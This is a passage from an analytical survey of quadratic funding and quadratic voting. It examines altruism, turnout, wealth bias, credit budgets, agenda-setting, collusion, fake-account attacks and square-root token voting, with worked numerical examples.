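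The losses themselves are small, however. With 200 people and an elasticity of 1, the project should receive about $300, and the expected loss is about 8 cents. Because people's preferences are independent, unexpectedly high and low values mostly cancel out, and the planner and the donors both come close to the right amount. The errors would be larger if some unknown factor raised or lowered everyone's value together.

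Freitas and Maldonado contrast their results with Lalley and Weyl's theorem that quadratic voting becomes efficient in large groups, but the contrast depends on how the loss is measured. In dollars, the loss from quadratic funding grows faster and faster as the group grows when η is 1/4, grows roughly in proportion to the group when η is just below 1/2, levels off when η is 1, and falls when η is 3/2. As a share of the project's funding, it shrinks as the group grows at all four elasticities. Lalley and Weyl also measure inefficiency as a share, in their case of what is at stake, and the loss from voting does not always vanish in dollars. In the town where values ranged from −$100 to $300, the expected loss was about 0.01% of $1 million, or $100, and it would still be about $100 in a town ten times as large.

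Asking donors for more information does not restore efficiency. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* considers a version in which people report how much they value every possible level of funding and the organiser works out the gifts. People would misreport their values to change what the organiser charges everyone else. No mechanism with a single round of reports can reproduce the result quadratic funding achieves when donors know one another's values. Several rounds might do better, but nobody had shown this. Donors could also use early gifts to encourage others to give more later.

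### When donors care about other people

Many people give to projects because they want others to benefit. Suppose each donor values a dollar of benefit to anyone else in the group at θ dollars, where θ is between 0 and 1. With N people in the group, donor i now stops giving when

(Vᵢ′(F) + θ × the sum of everyone else's marginal benefits) × S/√cᵢ = 1

Dividing by S/√cᵢ and adding over all donors gives

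V₁′(F) + V₂′(F) + … + Vₙ′(F) = 1/(1 + θ(N − 1))

The efficient value of this sum is 1, so the project receives too much, and the overfunding grows with the size of the group. The table shows the results for the 100 people who each value funding at 2√F dollars.

| Weight on others' benefits (θ) | Project receives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.005 | $22,350 | $7,550 |
| 0.01 | $39,601 | $199 |
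| 0.1 | $1,188,100 | −$970,100 |

If each person values a neighbour's dollar at one cent, the net benefit falls to $199, the same as voluntary giving achieves without a top-up. The net benefit falls much less if people instead enjoy the act of giving. If each dollar given brings the giver 20 cents of satisfaction, whatever the project does with it, the marginal benefits add up to 0.8 in a group of any size. The same project then receives $15,625 and produces a net benefit of $9,375, not counting that satisfaction.

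When donors do not benefit from a project themselves, funding depends on how many people sympathise with those who do. Suppose each donor in a city values a dollar of benefit to a distant village at 5 cents. With 100 donors, funding for a well in the village stops when another dollar would bring the villagers only 20 cents of benefit. With ten donors, it stops when another dollar would still bring them $2 of benefit.

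One reply is that a donor's satisfaction at helping others is itself a benefit, so the amount an altruist would pay for other people's sake is part of the altruist's own value. If that value counts, the donors' marginal benefits add up to 1 and quadratic funding is efficient. But this measure counts a villager's clean water once for the villager and again for every well-wisher, so a village with many well-wishers should get a better well than an equally needy village that nobody has heard of. A sponsor who wants to do the most good for the villagers would probably reject that measure.

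The overfunding also depends on donors caring about the people a project helps while ignoring the cost to the sponsor. If donors instead give the sponsor's money the same weight, θ, as their neighbours' benefits, each cares partly about her own gain and partly about the total net benefit. At the efficient equilibrium, a small change in her gift improves neither, so the marginal benefits still add up to 1. Miller and colleagues attribute quadratic funding's problems on Gitcoin to its assumption that people are isolated and selfish, and they propose a different formula for donors with social ties.

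Quadratic voting copes better with altruism. If everyone is equally pivotal and weighs other people's values by θ, the vote total is

(p/2) × (1 + θ(N − 1)) × U

where p is the marginal pivotality and U is the sum of everyone's own values. Altruism makes the total larger but does not change its sign, so the same side wins.

This requires voters to judge correctly what others want. In a town of 1,001 people with a θ of 0.01, beliefs about the other 1,000 residents carry about ten times as much weight in the total as residents' own values. If everyone wrongly believes a proposal would hurt most of their neighbours, they could vote down something nearly all of them want.

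The sympathy must also extend to everyone equally. Suppose a new park would be worth $10 to each of 100 people but would destroy one resident's home, which the resident values at $600. The park is efficient because the gains exceed the loss by $400. But if each of the 100 gives the resident's loss a weight of 5% and gives no weight to the other users' gains, the loss counts as $30 to each of them, which outweighs their own $10 gain, and all 100 vote against the park. Many would think this the better decision, even though it is inefficient.

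### Why people vote and how many votes they buy

One person's vote is so unlikely to decide a large election that self-interest can hardly explain why anyone votes. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, cite estimates that a vote had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election, and has about a one in 89,000 chance of deciding a typical race for the House of Representatives. They conclude that most people vote for other reasons, such as civic duty.

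Suppose a voter would pay $10,000 to change the result, and their vote has a one in a million chance of doing so. Under quadratic voting, their best choice is to buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025, a four-hundredth of a cent. But someone who has taken the trouble to vote is unlikely to spend so little, and might round up to a dollar.

If even a modest fraction of people do this, their votes far outnumber everyone else's. Suppose one in ten of a city's million voters pays a dollar for one vote, and the rest buy 0.005 votes each. The first group casts 100,000 votes and the second 4,500. A close result becomes even less likely, so voters who calculate carefully buy even fewer votes. If people in the first group spend a dollar whether their stakes are large or small, the outcome is close to majority rule. Kaplow and Kominers do not think this is necessarily a criticism, but it would remove the main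 reason for adopting quadratic voting.

Weyl models two other ways people might depart from strict self-interest, and gets more encouraging results. In one, people overestimate the chance that their vote will matter. In the other, they enjoy expressing their views, and each vote satisfies them in proportion to their value. In both, the strength of the effect varies randomly from person to person and is unrelated to their value.

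When one side is clearly ahead, these motives can make quadratic voting more efficient by deterring extremists. In the earlier example of a town of 10,001 residents, the supporters led by only about ten votes, so an intense opponent could overcome their lead for about $100. If residents instead buy one vote for every $100 of value to express themselves, the lead is about 10,000 votes, and one opponent would have to spend about $100 million to overcome it. Weyl claims that when values have a long tail like that of US incomes, expressive voting makes inefficiency fall with the square of the population instead of its square root.

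When the two sides are balanced, the random variation between people does some lasting harm. If σ is its standard deviation relative to an average of 1, the inefficiency in a large population approaches

1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + σ²))

This inefficiency is about 5% when σ is 0.5 and 15% when σ is 1. Majority rule has an inefficiency of about 10% in a balanced contest with normally distributed values, so by this formula majority rule does better once σ exceeds about 0.76. (Weyl gives this threshold as 57%, the corresponding value of σ².) If people instead care about their share of all the votes cast, the loss disappears in large populations. It is at most about 0.25% in a town of 10,000 when σ is 1.

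These results do not answer Kaplow and Kominers's objection, because Weyl's expressive voters still buy more votes when they care more, whereas someone who pays a dollar out of duty spends the same whatever the stakes. In a variant that Weyl mentions without giving details, people overestimate their influence unless they pay for a better estimate, and quadratic voting then behaves more like majority rule. Which model fits better depends on whether people's spending rises with their stakes even when they are not calculating. The problem is less severe in small groups. In the balanced town of 10,001, a resident with $100 at stake had reason to spend 17 cents, so rounding up to a dollar would distort the result less than it would in a larger electorate.

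Quadratic voting could also change who votes. Kaplow and Kominers argue that low turnout does no harm if voters resemble non-voters, but that any outcome is possible if they differ. They speculate that the system's complexity could put off people who dislike calculation, and that having to pay could weaken the sense of civic duty. They later developed the underlying model in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (2020), where only the direct costs and benefits of voting determine who takes part.

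Suppose instead that people vote only when the expected gain exceeds the effort of voting. Under majority rule, the gain from voting is proportional to a person's value. If the effort varies widely and is close to zero for some people, turnout is also proportional to value, and majority rule becomes efficient. Under quadratic voting, the gain is proportional to the square of the value. People with twice as much at stake are therefore four times as likely to vote, and they also buy twice as many votes, so on average they cast eight times as many.

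Suppose that for every three people who gain $10 from a proposal, one person loses $20. The proposal should pass. With voluntary turnout, it passes by three votes to two under majority rule but fails by eight to three under quadratic voting. Kaplow and Kominers consider this result interesting but of little practical importance, because almost nobody votes in a large election in this model, and real turnout is much higher.

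### When one side is better informed

Random misjudgements of the chance that a vote will be decisive largely cancel out within each side, but a difference between the two sides' estimates can change the result. Suppose a spending project's supporters think an extra vote has a one in a million chance of being decisive, while the taxpayers who would pay for it put the chance at two in a million. The taxpayers then buy twice as many votes per dollar at stake, and they defeat any project worth less than twice its cost.

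The same difference would distort decisions about how much to spend. In the earlier street lighting example, the efficient budget was $10,000. Suppose one group gets all the benefit of the lighting and another group pays for it. If the taxpayers buy twice as many votes per dollar, they can block any increase once another dollar of lighting is worth less than $2. Spending then stops at $2,500, and the net benefit falls from $10,000 to $7,500.

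Such differences could easily arise, because information takes effort to gather and people often get it from groups they belong to. A trade association or a union can easily tell its members how close a contest is and what they stand to gain or lose, and it may exaggerate both. People whose interests are small and scattered have no such source. Quadratic voting could then favour organised groups with concentrated interests, even if their members never coordinate their purchases.

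The rising price of votes under quadratic voting also gives people with large stakes a reason to spend money on persuasion. Suppose someone is willing to spend $10,000 on a proposal, and every $50 of advertising brings in one more vote from other people. Spending all of it on their own votes would buy 100. But beyond 25 votes, each one costs more than $50, so they get more votes by buying 25 for $625 and spending the rest on advertising, which produces about 212 in total.

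But advertising also works under majority rule. If it were equally effective there, the same $10,000 would bring in 200 votes, so quadratic voting adds little to the advantage that money already has. Quadratic voting is therefore more likely to improve on majority rule when the present system neglects a minority with a lot at stake, as with same-sex marriage, and more likely to do harm when organised interests, such as government contractors, already have too much influence.

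Weyl acknowledges that quadratic voting would probably remain inefficient even in large populations if misjudgements were related to people's values, but does not consider this particularly realistic. Whether such misjudgements change the result depends on their size. In the earlier Proposition 8 example, the ban failed by 40 votes to 24 for every hundred voters. If its supporters had thought their votes twice as likely to matter as its opponents did, they would have cast 48 votes, and the ban would have passed. A difference of up to about 1.6 to 1 would have left the result unchanged. Public polls would help keep the difference small by giving both sides the same evidence about how close the contest is.

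## Money, equal credit budgets and what counts as efficient

The efficiency results for quadratic voting add up what people would pay, so they treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone. In practice, an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has plenty. If a proposal would improve two people's lives equally, the richer one will pay more for it, because she gives up less by paying. Let g be the welfare a voter gains from a proposal and m the welfare that one more dollar brings her. The proposal is then worth g/m dollars to her, and she buys

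v = (p/2) × (g/m)

votes, where p is again the marginal pivotality. Quadratic voting therefore picks the side with the larger sum of g/m. A utilitarian, who judges decisions by total welfare, wants the side with the larger sum of g.

If m, the marginal utility of money, is inversely proportional to wealth, someone ten times as rich buys ten times as many votes for the same gain in welfare, and pays a hundred times as much. This does no harm when wealth and opinion are unrelated. If rich and poor have the same mix of gains and losses, each group's votes favour the option with more total welfare, and the extra votes of the rich only widen its margin.

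The result can change when the two groups want different things. Suppose a town has 200 rich and 800 poor residents, and a dollar matters ten times as much to the poor. Each rich resident would pay $1,000 for a marina that would replace the public beach, and each poor resident would pay $200 to stop it. If each vote changes the chance of winning by one percentage point, the rich buy five votes each and the poor buy one, so the marina wins by 1,000 votes to 800. The marina is efficient because the rich gain $200,000 and the poor lose $160,000, but the poor lose eight times as much welfare as the rich gain.

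Majority rule would save the beach, but it would do so even if the poor residents hardly cared. The table varies how much each poor resident would pay to save the beach.

| Each poor resident would pay | Better for total welfare | Quadratic voting | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $25 | Marina | Marina | Beach |
| $25 to $250 | Beach | Marina | Beach |
| More than $250 | Beach | Beach | Beach |

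Which system does better therefore depends on how often votes fall in the first row rather than the second, and that frequency cannot be determined from the theory of quadratic voting.

### Replies to the wealth objection

Posner and Weyl reply that the squared price limits how many votes a rich person can buy. To outvote 1,000 poor people who spend $1 each, one rich person would have to spend more than $1 million. They also calculate that Silvio Berlusconi, the billionaire and former Italian prime minister, could have spent half his fortune on a single election and bought less than 0.2% of the vote.

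This is a good answer to the fear of a single tycoon, but not to the fear of a rich class. A hundred rich people who agree can match the same 1,000 opponents for $100 each. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a paper on voting with digital tokens, gives the usual rule of thumb that a holder with 100 times the balance gets only ten times the votes. That holds when people spend everything they have. When they choose how much to spend, the rich spend more. Squaring the cost is meant to keep votes proportional to what people will pay, so it cannot also correct for wealth.

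Posner and Weyl add that the rich are often on both sides of an issue, which would make the cases in the first two table rows equally rare. But in a footnote they cite evidence that the wealthiest Americans tend to be on the same side.

Another reply is that the organiser returns the money, so the rich in effect pay the poor for influence. In the marina vote, residents spend $5,800 in total and each gets back about $5.80. A poor resident ends up $4.80 ahead after paying for their votes, but loses a beach they value at $200. The refund compensates people even less in a large population, because each person's spending shrinks towards zero. It also moves money from people who care about the outcome to people who don't, so when the poor have more at stake, money can flow from poor to rich.

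Posner and Weyl have a stronger case when they say that the rich could not use quadratic voting simply to take money from the poor. Suppose a law would take $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and give $50 to everyone in the top 1%. The total gains equal the total losses, so if people voted in proportion to what they stood to gain or lose, the vote would tie, and any administrative cost would defeat the law. But transfers from rich to poor would fail for the same reason, including compensation for people harmed by an earlier decision. And a law that takes $100 from the poor and gives the rich $101 should pass, because the gains exceed the losses.

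Posner and Weyl expect redistribution to win support as insurance, since people who do not know how their lives will turn out want protection against poverty. If nobody knew anything about their prospects, everyone would back the same policy and any voting rule would adopt it. Posner and Weyl acknowledge that quadratic voting would favour abolishing redistributive taxes if everyone knew their prospects exactly. They think real conditions lie between these cases and would give a result close to the first, but they do not measure this. Altruism among the rich could also produce some redistribution.

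A further defence relies on the tax system. If taxes already strike the best balance between equality and the incentive to work, a dollar benefits society equally whoever receives it, because the prospect of getting rich encourages work that yields tax revenue. Willingness to pay would then be a fair measure of welfare. This defence holds only if taxes are close to ideal, and a voting system must also work when they are not.

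The organiser could instead charge richer people more by pricing votes as a share of income, as Posner and Weyl suggest. If one vote cost 0.1% of a voter's income, two would cost 0.4% and three 0.9%. When m is inversely proportional to income, this exactly cancels the bias, and votes become proportional to g. Ordinary quadratic voting needs no information about voters, but this version requires someone to decide how quickly a dollar loses importance as people get richer. That decision is partly a moral judgement and would be awkward to write into an electoral law.

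### Equal say, and whether intensity should count

Many people would object to buying votes with money even if it always produced good decisions. Democratic countries ban vote buying. Posner and Weyl argue that the ban makes sense under majority rule, where buying votes gives power to the rich and the fanatical, but serves no purpose when the cost is the square of the number of votes bought. They note that company shareholders can already buy votes.

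Critics reply that citizens are entitled to an equal opportunity to influence major decisions, whatever the results. If two countries go to war for equally good reasons but only one consulted its citizens, the other's citizens have a complaint. On this view, people of equal wealth may cast unequal numbers of votes, since anyone who cast fewer chose to. When wealth is unequal, the poor give up more for each vote, and in the extreme case, those who cannot afford any have effectively lost the right to vote.

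Posner and Weyl answer that money already buys influence. They attribute Berlusconi's election victories mainly to his wealth, and expect quadratic voting to make advertising less effective, because the undecided people whom advertisers now target would buy few votes. Critics think it is worse to write the advantage of wealth into the voting rule, because that signals that society does not care about giving everyone an equal say. Majority rule has a weakness here too, because a permanent minority can have equal votes and never win.

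According to *Vote markets democracy and relational egalitarianism*, most philosophers who have examined vote markets see at least some moral reason not to legalise them. The paper argues that vote markets are wrong because citizens fail to relate to one another as equals, an objection that applies even where the rich have no advantage over the poor.

Others doubt that strength of feeling should decide political questions, since whether abortion is murder, for example, does not depend on what anyone would pay to ban it. Posner and Weyl accept that quadratic voting would not have stopped Proposition 8 if gay and lesbian Californians had been too few or too poor, but they add that courts also protect minorities only when enough judges are willing. *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015) argues that formal efficiency is too narrow a standard for judging political processes.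 All the results so far assume fixed preferences, and none measures whether a voting system helps people form better ones.

On matters such as national defence, citizens may want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. Defenders of quadratic voting suggest that people who know more could then buy more votes. Weyl's example of voters with unreliable hints gave this some support. But *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* shows that when voters lack full information, quadratic voting can do worse than a system where every vote costs the same. Under quadratic voting, each extra vote costs more than the last, which can discourage well-informed voters from buying enough votes to convey what they know.

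### Voting with equal budgets of credits

Voice credits remove the direct link between wealth and voting power. Lalley and Weyl accept that using real money may be unjust in an unequal society, and they describe a version in which each voter receives a stock of credits to spend on many yes-or-no decisions. Voters still spend the square of the number of votes they cast, but they now give up influence over other decisions instead of money.

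Suppose a voter has B credits for a ballot and no other use for them. Issue k is worth uₖ to her, in any unit she likes, and one more vote on it raises her chance of winning by pₖ. That vote brings an expected benefit of pₖ × uₖ and costs 2vₖ credits. If a credit brought her more benefit on one issue than on another, she would move credits between them, so the benefit per credit must be the same everywhere. Call this benefit λ. It is her shadow price of credits, meaning what one more credit would be worth to her. Then

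vₖ = (pₖ × uₖ)/(2λ)

A voter's votes on each issue are proportional to its value to her times the chance that an extra vote changes the outcome, divided by her own shadow price of credits, λ. The squares of her votes must add up to her credit budget, B, which determines λ. The table shows three voters with 25 credits each and two issues on which an extra vote is equally likely to change the outcome.

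| Value of the two issues | Votes cast | Shadow price, compared with the first voter's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 300 and 400 | 3 and 4 | 100 |
| 200 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 40 |

The first two voters cast the same votes although the second has a hundred times as much at stake. In the formula, λ replaces the m used when people pay with money. Paying with money gives extra weight to people for whom a dollar matters little, while voting with credits gives extra weight to people with little at stake on the whole ballot, because a credit matters little to them.

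This can lead to very inefficient decisions. If the second voter supports both proposals and two people oppose them, each with a value of 3 on the first and 4 on the second, the first loses by six votes to three and the second by eight to four. By rejecting the first proposal, the group gives up a benefit of 300 to avoid losses totaling 6.

Credits can still produce decisions that everyone prefers to those of majority rule. Suppose three neighbours each have a favourite project worth 4 to them, and each loses 1 from each of the other two projects. A majority would reject all three. With 18 credits each, every neighbour casts four votes for their favourite, using 16 credits, and one vote against each of the others, using 1 credit each. Every project passes by four votes to two, and every neighbour gains 2 overall.

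Equal budgets also largely meet the demand for an equal say. Someone who casts five votes on one issue gives up influence on the rest, and anyone else could have done the same. But the system can no longer compare how much different people have at stake overall. Lalley and Weyl get around this by assuming that society considers the division of credits fair, in the sense that the best decision is the one that maximises total value measured in credits. Anyone who thinks that a person with more at stake deserves more say will reject that premise. Posner and Weyl expect smaller efficiency gains from credits than from money. Hasen (2019), in *QV or Not QV?*, is sceptical even of the egalitarian version and would rather use quadratic voting to distribute public money to election campaigns.

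The gains also require more than one issue. If the ballot has a single yes-or-no question and unspent credits are worthless, everyone spends their whole budget on it and the result is majority rule.

### Why the large-population theorem does not carry over

Lalley and Weyl prove that charging the square of the number of votes is the right rule for credits if voters are price-takers. Their separate theorem about equilibrium in large populations applies to one decision and a currency whose value to the voter does not change.

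Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, found no earlier rigorous analysis of fixed budgets and set out a formal model for a ballot with several options. They argue informally that the earlier results carry over to fixed budgets, because when people pay with money, each person spends less as the population grows, so any budget is enough in a large enough society. But credits in their model have no use outside the ballot, so voters have no reason to hold any back, and spending need not shrink as the population grows. The argument suits Lalley and Weyl's version better, because it lets people save credits for many later decisions.

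A fixed budget also limits extremists. With 25 credits, nobody can cast more than five votes on an issue, so no single opponent can overturn a large lead. When voters pay with money, the possibility of such an opponent keeps a vote's chance of being decisive from vanishing when one side is ahead. Without that possibility, voters may have to divide their credits by comparing extremely small chances of a tie on each issue.

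Another difficulty is that the number of votes a person casts on one issue depends on how much they care about the others. Suppose two people have 25 credits each and care equally about a car park, which one supports and the other opposes. If the opponent values the car park issue at 3 and a library at 4, she casts three votes against the car park and spends her remaining credits on the library. The supporter cares about nothing else and casts five votes for the car park. In a large population, such differences cancel out if they are unrelated to people's views on parking. If drivers tend not to use the library, the differences do not cancel out, and the car park can win when it should lose, however many people vote.

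Georgescu and colleagues prove that a computer can check reasonably quickly whether a given set of votes is an equilibrium, but not that equilibria under fixed budgets are efficient.

### Who decides what goes on the ballot

When people pay for quadratic votes with money, the refund gives those with no interest in the result a reason to propose divisive options. Suppose one of three neighbours doesn't care about either of two possible proposals. The first would bring one of his neighbours $100 and cost the other $20, while the second would bring one $100 and cost the other $100. If each vote changes the chance of winning by ten percentage points, the two spend $26 on the first proposal and $50 on the second. The third neighbour receives half of this, so he gains $13 from the first proposal, which has a net benefit of $80, and $25 from the second, which has none. In an election, the same incentive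 favours candidates with sharply opposed platforms. The incentive is much weaker in a large town, where one proposal adds little to anyone's refund, and it disappears if people vote with credits that the organiser does not hand back.

Whether people vote with money or credits, a proposer can get a harmful project passed by bundling it with a more beneficial one. If one project brings a net benefit of $100 and another a net loss of $60, people who pay with money will pass the first and reject the second. Together the projects bring a net benefit of $40, so both will pass if the proposer can insist on a single vote.

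Credit budgets make the choice of issues more important, because each added issue draws votes away from the others. Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a slightly worse copy of an option does not change the winner, but they assume that nobody changes their votes for the other options. A supporter with 25 credits who splits them equally between both copies casts about 3.5 votes for each, instead of five for a single option. An organiser could therefore weaken a popular option by adding a near-duplicate.

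A group can also use a threatening proposal to exhaust its opponents' credits. Suppose 60 residents oppose a new road and 40 support it. Everyone has 25 credits and values the road at 3 and one other issue at 4, so each person casts 3 votes on the road, and it loses by 180 votes to 120. The road's supporters then add a proposal to close a school. They don't care about the school, but each opponent of the road values keeping it open at 12. If the results on all three issues seem equally likely to be close, each opponent spends most of their credits on the school and has only 1.15 votes left for the road, which now passes by 120 votes to 69. The tactic fails if the opponents realise that nobody will spend credits on closing the school, because they can then defend it with a few votes and keep the rest of their credits for the road.

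## Collusion and fake identities

Under quadratic voting, splitting a sum among n people or accounts multiplies the votes it buys by √n. One person can buy 10 votes with $100, but four people who split the $100 equally can buy 20. Under quadratic funding, splitting a gift this way multiplies the project's total by n.

Both mechanisms deliberately favor larger groups, because 100 people who each buy one vote have more at stake between them than one person who buys ten. But they also favor people who only appear to be acting separately. This can happen through collusion, in which several real people coordinate their votes or contributions for joint gain, or through a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many.

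Colluding voters also want to buy more votes, because each considers what a vote is worth to the others. Suppose ten residents each value a park at $1,000, and an extra vote raises its chance by a tenth of a percentage point. Acting alone, each buys half a vote for 25 cents. An extra vote is worth $10 to the group, so if they act in their joint interest, each buys five votes for $25. Together they then cast 50 votes instead of five, which equals the votes of 100 independent opponents with the same stakes. Weyl gives the general rule that a coalition of M people casts M times as many votes as its members would cast separately.

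*Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argues that this advantage keeps growing with the size of the group, and that groups that can coordinate are therefore favoured more under quadratic voting than under ordinary voting. A reader disagreed, replying that if v votes cost v^k, a higher k makes collusion more tempting, and one person, one vote is the extreme case. The reader is right about fake accounts, because splitting a sum among n accounts multiplies the votes it buys by n^(1 − 1/k), which is √n when k is 2 and approaches n as k grows. But people who already agree gain nothing by coordinating in a single majority vote, since each would cast their one vote for the same side anyway.

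### How small a coalition can be

Weyl estimates how large a secret coalition must be to make quadratic voting inefficient in a large population. The estimates are heuristic and assume the worst case, in which the people with the strongest preferences on one side collude and nobody else suspects it.

The danger is greatest when one side is ahead and values have fixed limits. In the earlier example of a town with 10,001 residents, values for the park ranged from −$100 to $300. A single opponent would have to pay $100 to overturn the supporters' lead of about ten votes, but a coalition could do it for much less.

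| Opponents in the coalition | Votes each | Cost to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 5 | $25 | $50 |
| 5 | 2 | $4 | $20 |
| 10 | 1 | $1 | $10 |

About 1,900 residents would pay more than $25 to stop the park. Any two of them could profit by working together to defeat it, even though it is worth about $1 million to the town. A larger town is no safer, because the lead stays at about ten votes regardless of population.

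Coalitions have less effect when the two sides balance, because the vote total then varies widely and a few extra votes matter less. Weyl estimates that, if values have fixed limits, a coalition does no lasting harm unless its size grows faster than the fourth root of the population. At that rate, a coalition would grow tenfold when the population grows 10,000-fold.

For California's vote on same-sex marriage, Weyl assumes that values have a long upper tail, like incomes. A coalition of three to seven people would then be enough, even statewide. The number grows roughly with the tenth root of the population, so a thousand times as many voters would only double it. Weyl prints a fourteenth root for contests where one side is ahead, but the derivation gives a tenth. He concedes that this is hardly better than VCG, which two people can defeat.

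### What holds coalitions back

Members of a coalition often gain by breaking their promises. Each of the ten park supporters agreed to buy five votes for $25. A member who secretly buys half a vote instead saves $24.75 and loses only $4.50 of expected benefit. Weyl finds that coalitions always face this problem in balanced contests with many voters. He also finds that the gain from cheating rises with the square of the difference between the number of votes a member promised to buy and the number they would buy alone.

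The temptation to cheat is much weaker when one side is ahead. Suppose two opponents of the park agree to buy five votes each. Once one has done so, the other can stop the park for $25. If stopping it is worth more than that to her, she keeps her promise without any enforcement. In the California calibration, Weyl estimates that the temptation to cheat still raises the number of colluders needed to nearly 100, but the temptation gives no such protection when values have fixed limits. Weyl expects the authorities to notice a coalition of 100, especially since its members would probably be wealthy and opinionated. He suggests outlawing collusion and rewarding informers.

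Other voters can also respond by buying more votes if they believe a coalition is probably at work, because they then expect a closer contest. Suppose the whole town knows that the ten most intense opponents of the park have joined forces. Stopping the park is worth about $1,000 to them in total. To deter them, the supporters must raise their lead from ten votes to about 100, which would cost the coalition $1,000 to overturn. A supporter who values the park at $100 would still pay only a hundredth of a cent.

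Weyl calculates that a coalition of California's 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage would raise expected inefficiency from 0.058% to about 0.5% if voters anticipated it. The coalition would need roughly 1,000 members to do serious harm. But voters' reactions limit the harm only if voters correctly judge how likely a coalition is and adjust their very small vote purchases in response. Voters don't react to a coalition they don't suspect, so a well-hidden one would need fewer members to do serious harm.

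A person who votes under fake identities has no partners who could betray them. Weyl estimates that one intense voter in California would need one or two dozen identities if nobody suspected the fraud, and hundreds of thousands if voters anticipated it. In the town of 10,001, an opponent of the park with two accounts could overturn the lead for $50. About 1,250 residents would pay more than that to stop the park.

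### Trading votes

Voters who want different things can also collude by supporting each other's causes. In *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) study this in a programme run by Optimism, a blockchain network, where selected voters divide money among projects that have already proved useful. In their model of quadratic voting, each voter has a fixed number of credits, and each project's share of the money is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the credits it receives from each voter.

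Suppose two voters have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different project. If each voter spends everything on their own favourite, each project gets 10 votes. If each voter instead gives 50 credits to both projects, each project gets 7.07 votes from each voter, or 14.1 in total. Trading support therefore multiplies each voter's influence by √2. With n voters and n favourite projects, the factor is √n.

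Each trader gains even more by cheating. If one voter spends all 100 credits on their own favourite while the other splits theirs equally between the two projects as agreed, the cheater's favourite gets 17.1 votes and the partner's gets 7.1. Yu and colleagues therefore expect trades to last mainly between people who vote together repeatedly, since a cheater would lose future cooperation. They suggest changing the voters often, but acknowledge that this could mean losing expertise.

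They also simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, and scored each attack by how much it changed the division of the money. Colluding voters changed it least under quadratic voting, with scores of 0.013 to 0.018, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 when projects were paid according to the median vote and 0.4 to 0.5 when they were paid according to the mean. When projects organised their supporters, the scores were about 0.25 under quadratic voting and over 9,000 under the other two rules.

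That last contrast is weak evidence about the voting rules, because the attacks differed so much in size. A score of 9,000 means about half the money or more changed hands. Under mean voting, each voter controls only 1/133 of the money, so about half the voters would have had to take part. In the published formulas, the attacks on the mean and the median replace every ballot, but the attack on quadratic voting replaces only the colluders' ballots.

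### Fake accounts and cartels in quadratic funding

Fake accounts are more dangerous under quadratic funding, because a fraudster can set up a project and keep whatever it receives. Buterin and colleagues illustrate this with capital-constrained quadratic funding and an α of 0.1, which means that the sponsor pays a tenth of the full top-up. A fraudster gives x dollars from each of 20 fake accounts to her own project. They calculate that the project receives

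0.1 × (20√x)² = 40x

so she doubles the 20x she spent. They conclude that the fraud becomes profitable at 1/α accounts, which is ten in this case.

This calculation leaves out the second part of their own formula, which passes on a share 1 − α of the gifts without a match. With n accounts, the project receives αn²x + (1 − α)nx. Subtracting the nx that the fraudster paid in gives

profit = α × n × (n − 1) × x

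With 20 accounts, the project receives 58x and the profit is 38x. Two accounts are enough to make a profit at any positive α.

| Fake accounts | Return on $1, matched part only | Return on $1, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.20 | $1.10 |
| 10 | $1.00 | $1.90 |
| 20 | $2.00 | $2.90 |
| 100 | $10.00 | $10.90 |

The profit grows in proportion to x until the sponsor's money runs out. When the organiser divides a fixed pool, the fraudster takes the money from other projects. Suppose 100 people each give $1 to a park, which would receive all of a $1,000 pool if no other project qualified for a match. A fraudster then gives $50 to her own project from each of 20 accounts. Her project's ideal match is $19,000 and the park's is $9,900, so she gets back her $1,000 plus $657 from the pool.

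A group of real people can do the same if they share the proceeds. Buterin and colleagues imagine a cartel of 100 members who each give $1,000 to a sham project, again with an α of 0.1. Counting only the matched part, the project receives $1 million, and each member gets $10,000 back, a profit of $9,000. If one member gives nothing, the total falls to $980,100 and her share falls by $199, but she saves $1,000, so she gains $801 by cheating. Including the unmatched gifts reduces her gain to $792.

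Her best choice is to give about $10, because a small gift still attracts a large match. If all the members cut their gifts to $10, each would prefer to give ten cents, and the scheme would collapse.

The cartel is this fragile only because α is low. If the sponsor paid the full top-up, the project would receive $10 million and each member $100,000. A member who gave nothing would then save $1,000 but receive $1,990 less, so the cartel would hold together. Cartels are therefore a greater risk for a sponsor who pays a large share of the top-up than for one who pays a small share.

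A cartel can also prevent cheating by paying only members who prove that they donated. Public records of donations, such as those on a blockchain, provide that proof. They also let a project's owner bribe strangers to donate to it, without having to trust them.

Buterin and colleagues see a paradox in wanting quadratic funding to build communities when it relies on people not already having ties strong enough to coordinate outside it. They recommend a modest α, audits of small groups that attract large sums, and penalties much larger than the fraud to make up for cases auditors miss. Later designs instead change the matching formula to discount gifts from people who appear to be connected.

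### Votes weighted by the square root of tokens

Some work on blockchain governance uses "quadratic voting" to mean a different rule. *Universally Composable On-Chain Quadratic Voting for Liquid Democracy*, for example, defines a person's voting power as the square root of their stake (the digital tokens they hold).

Voters under this rule keep their tokens and can use them again in the next vote. On a yes-or-no question, a holder who cares slightly therefore has no reason to cast fewer votes than one who cares a great deal. The number of votes reflects how many tokens holders have rather than how much they care. Lalley and Weyl's proof does not apply, because it depends on voters weighing the price of each extra vote against its benefit. The square root here serves only to limit the power of large holders.

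*Concave is the New Linear* shows that holders can escape that limit by dividing their tokens among many blockchain accounts, known as wallets. Suppose each extra wallet costs c tokens in transaction fees. A wallet that holds w tokens casts √w votes and uses up w + c tokens of the attacker's budget, so it yields √w/(w + c) votes per token. This is greatest when w equals c, which means that the attacker spends half the budget on fees. A budget of a tokens then produces

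a/(2√c)

votes, in direct proportion to a. If c is one token, 10,000 tokens produce 100 votes in a single wallet but 5,000 votes in 5,000 wallets.

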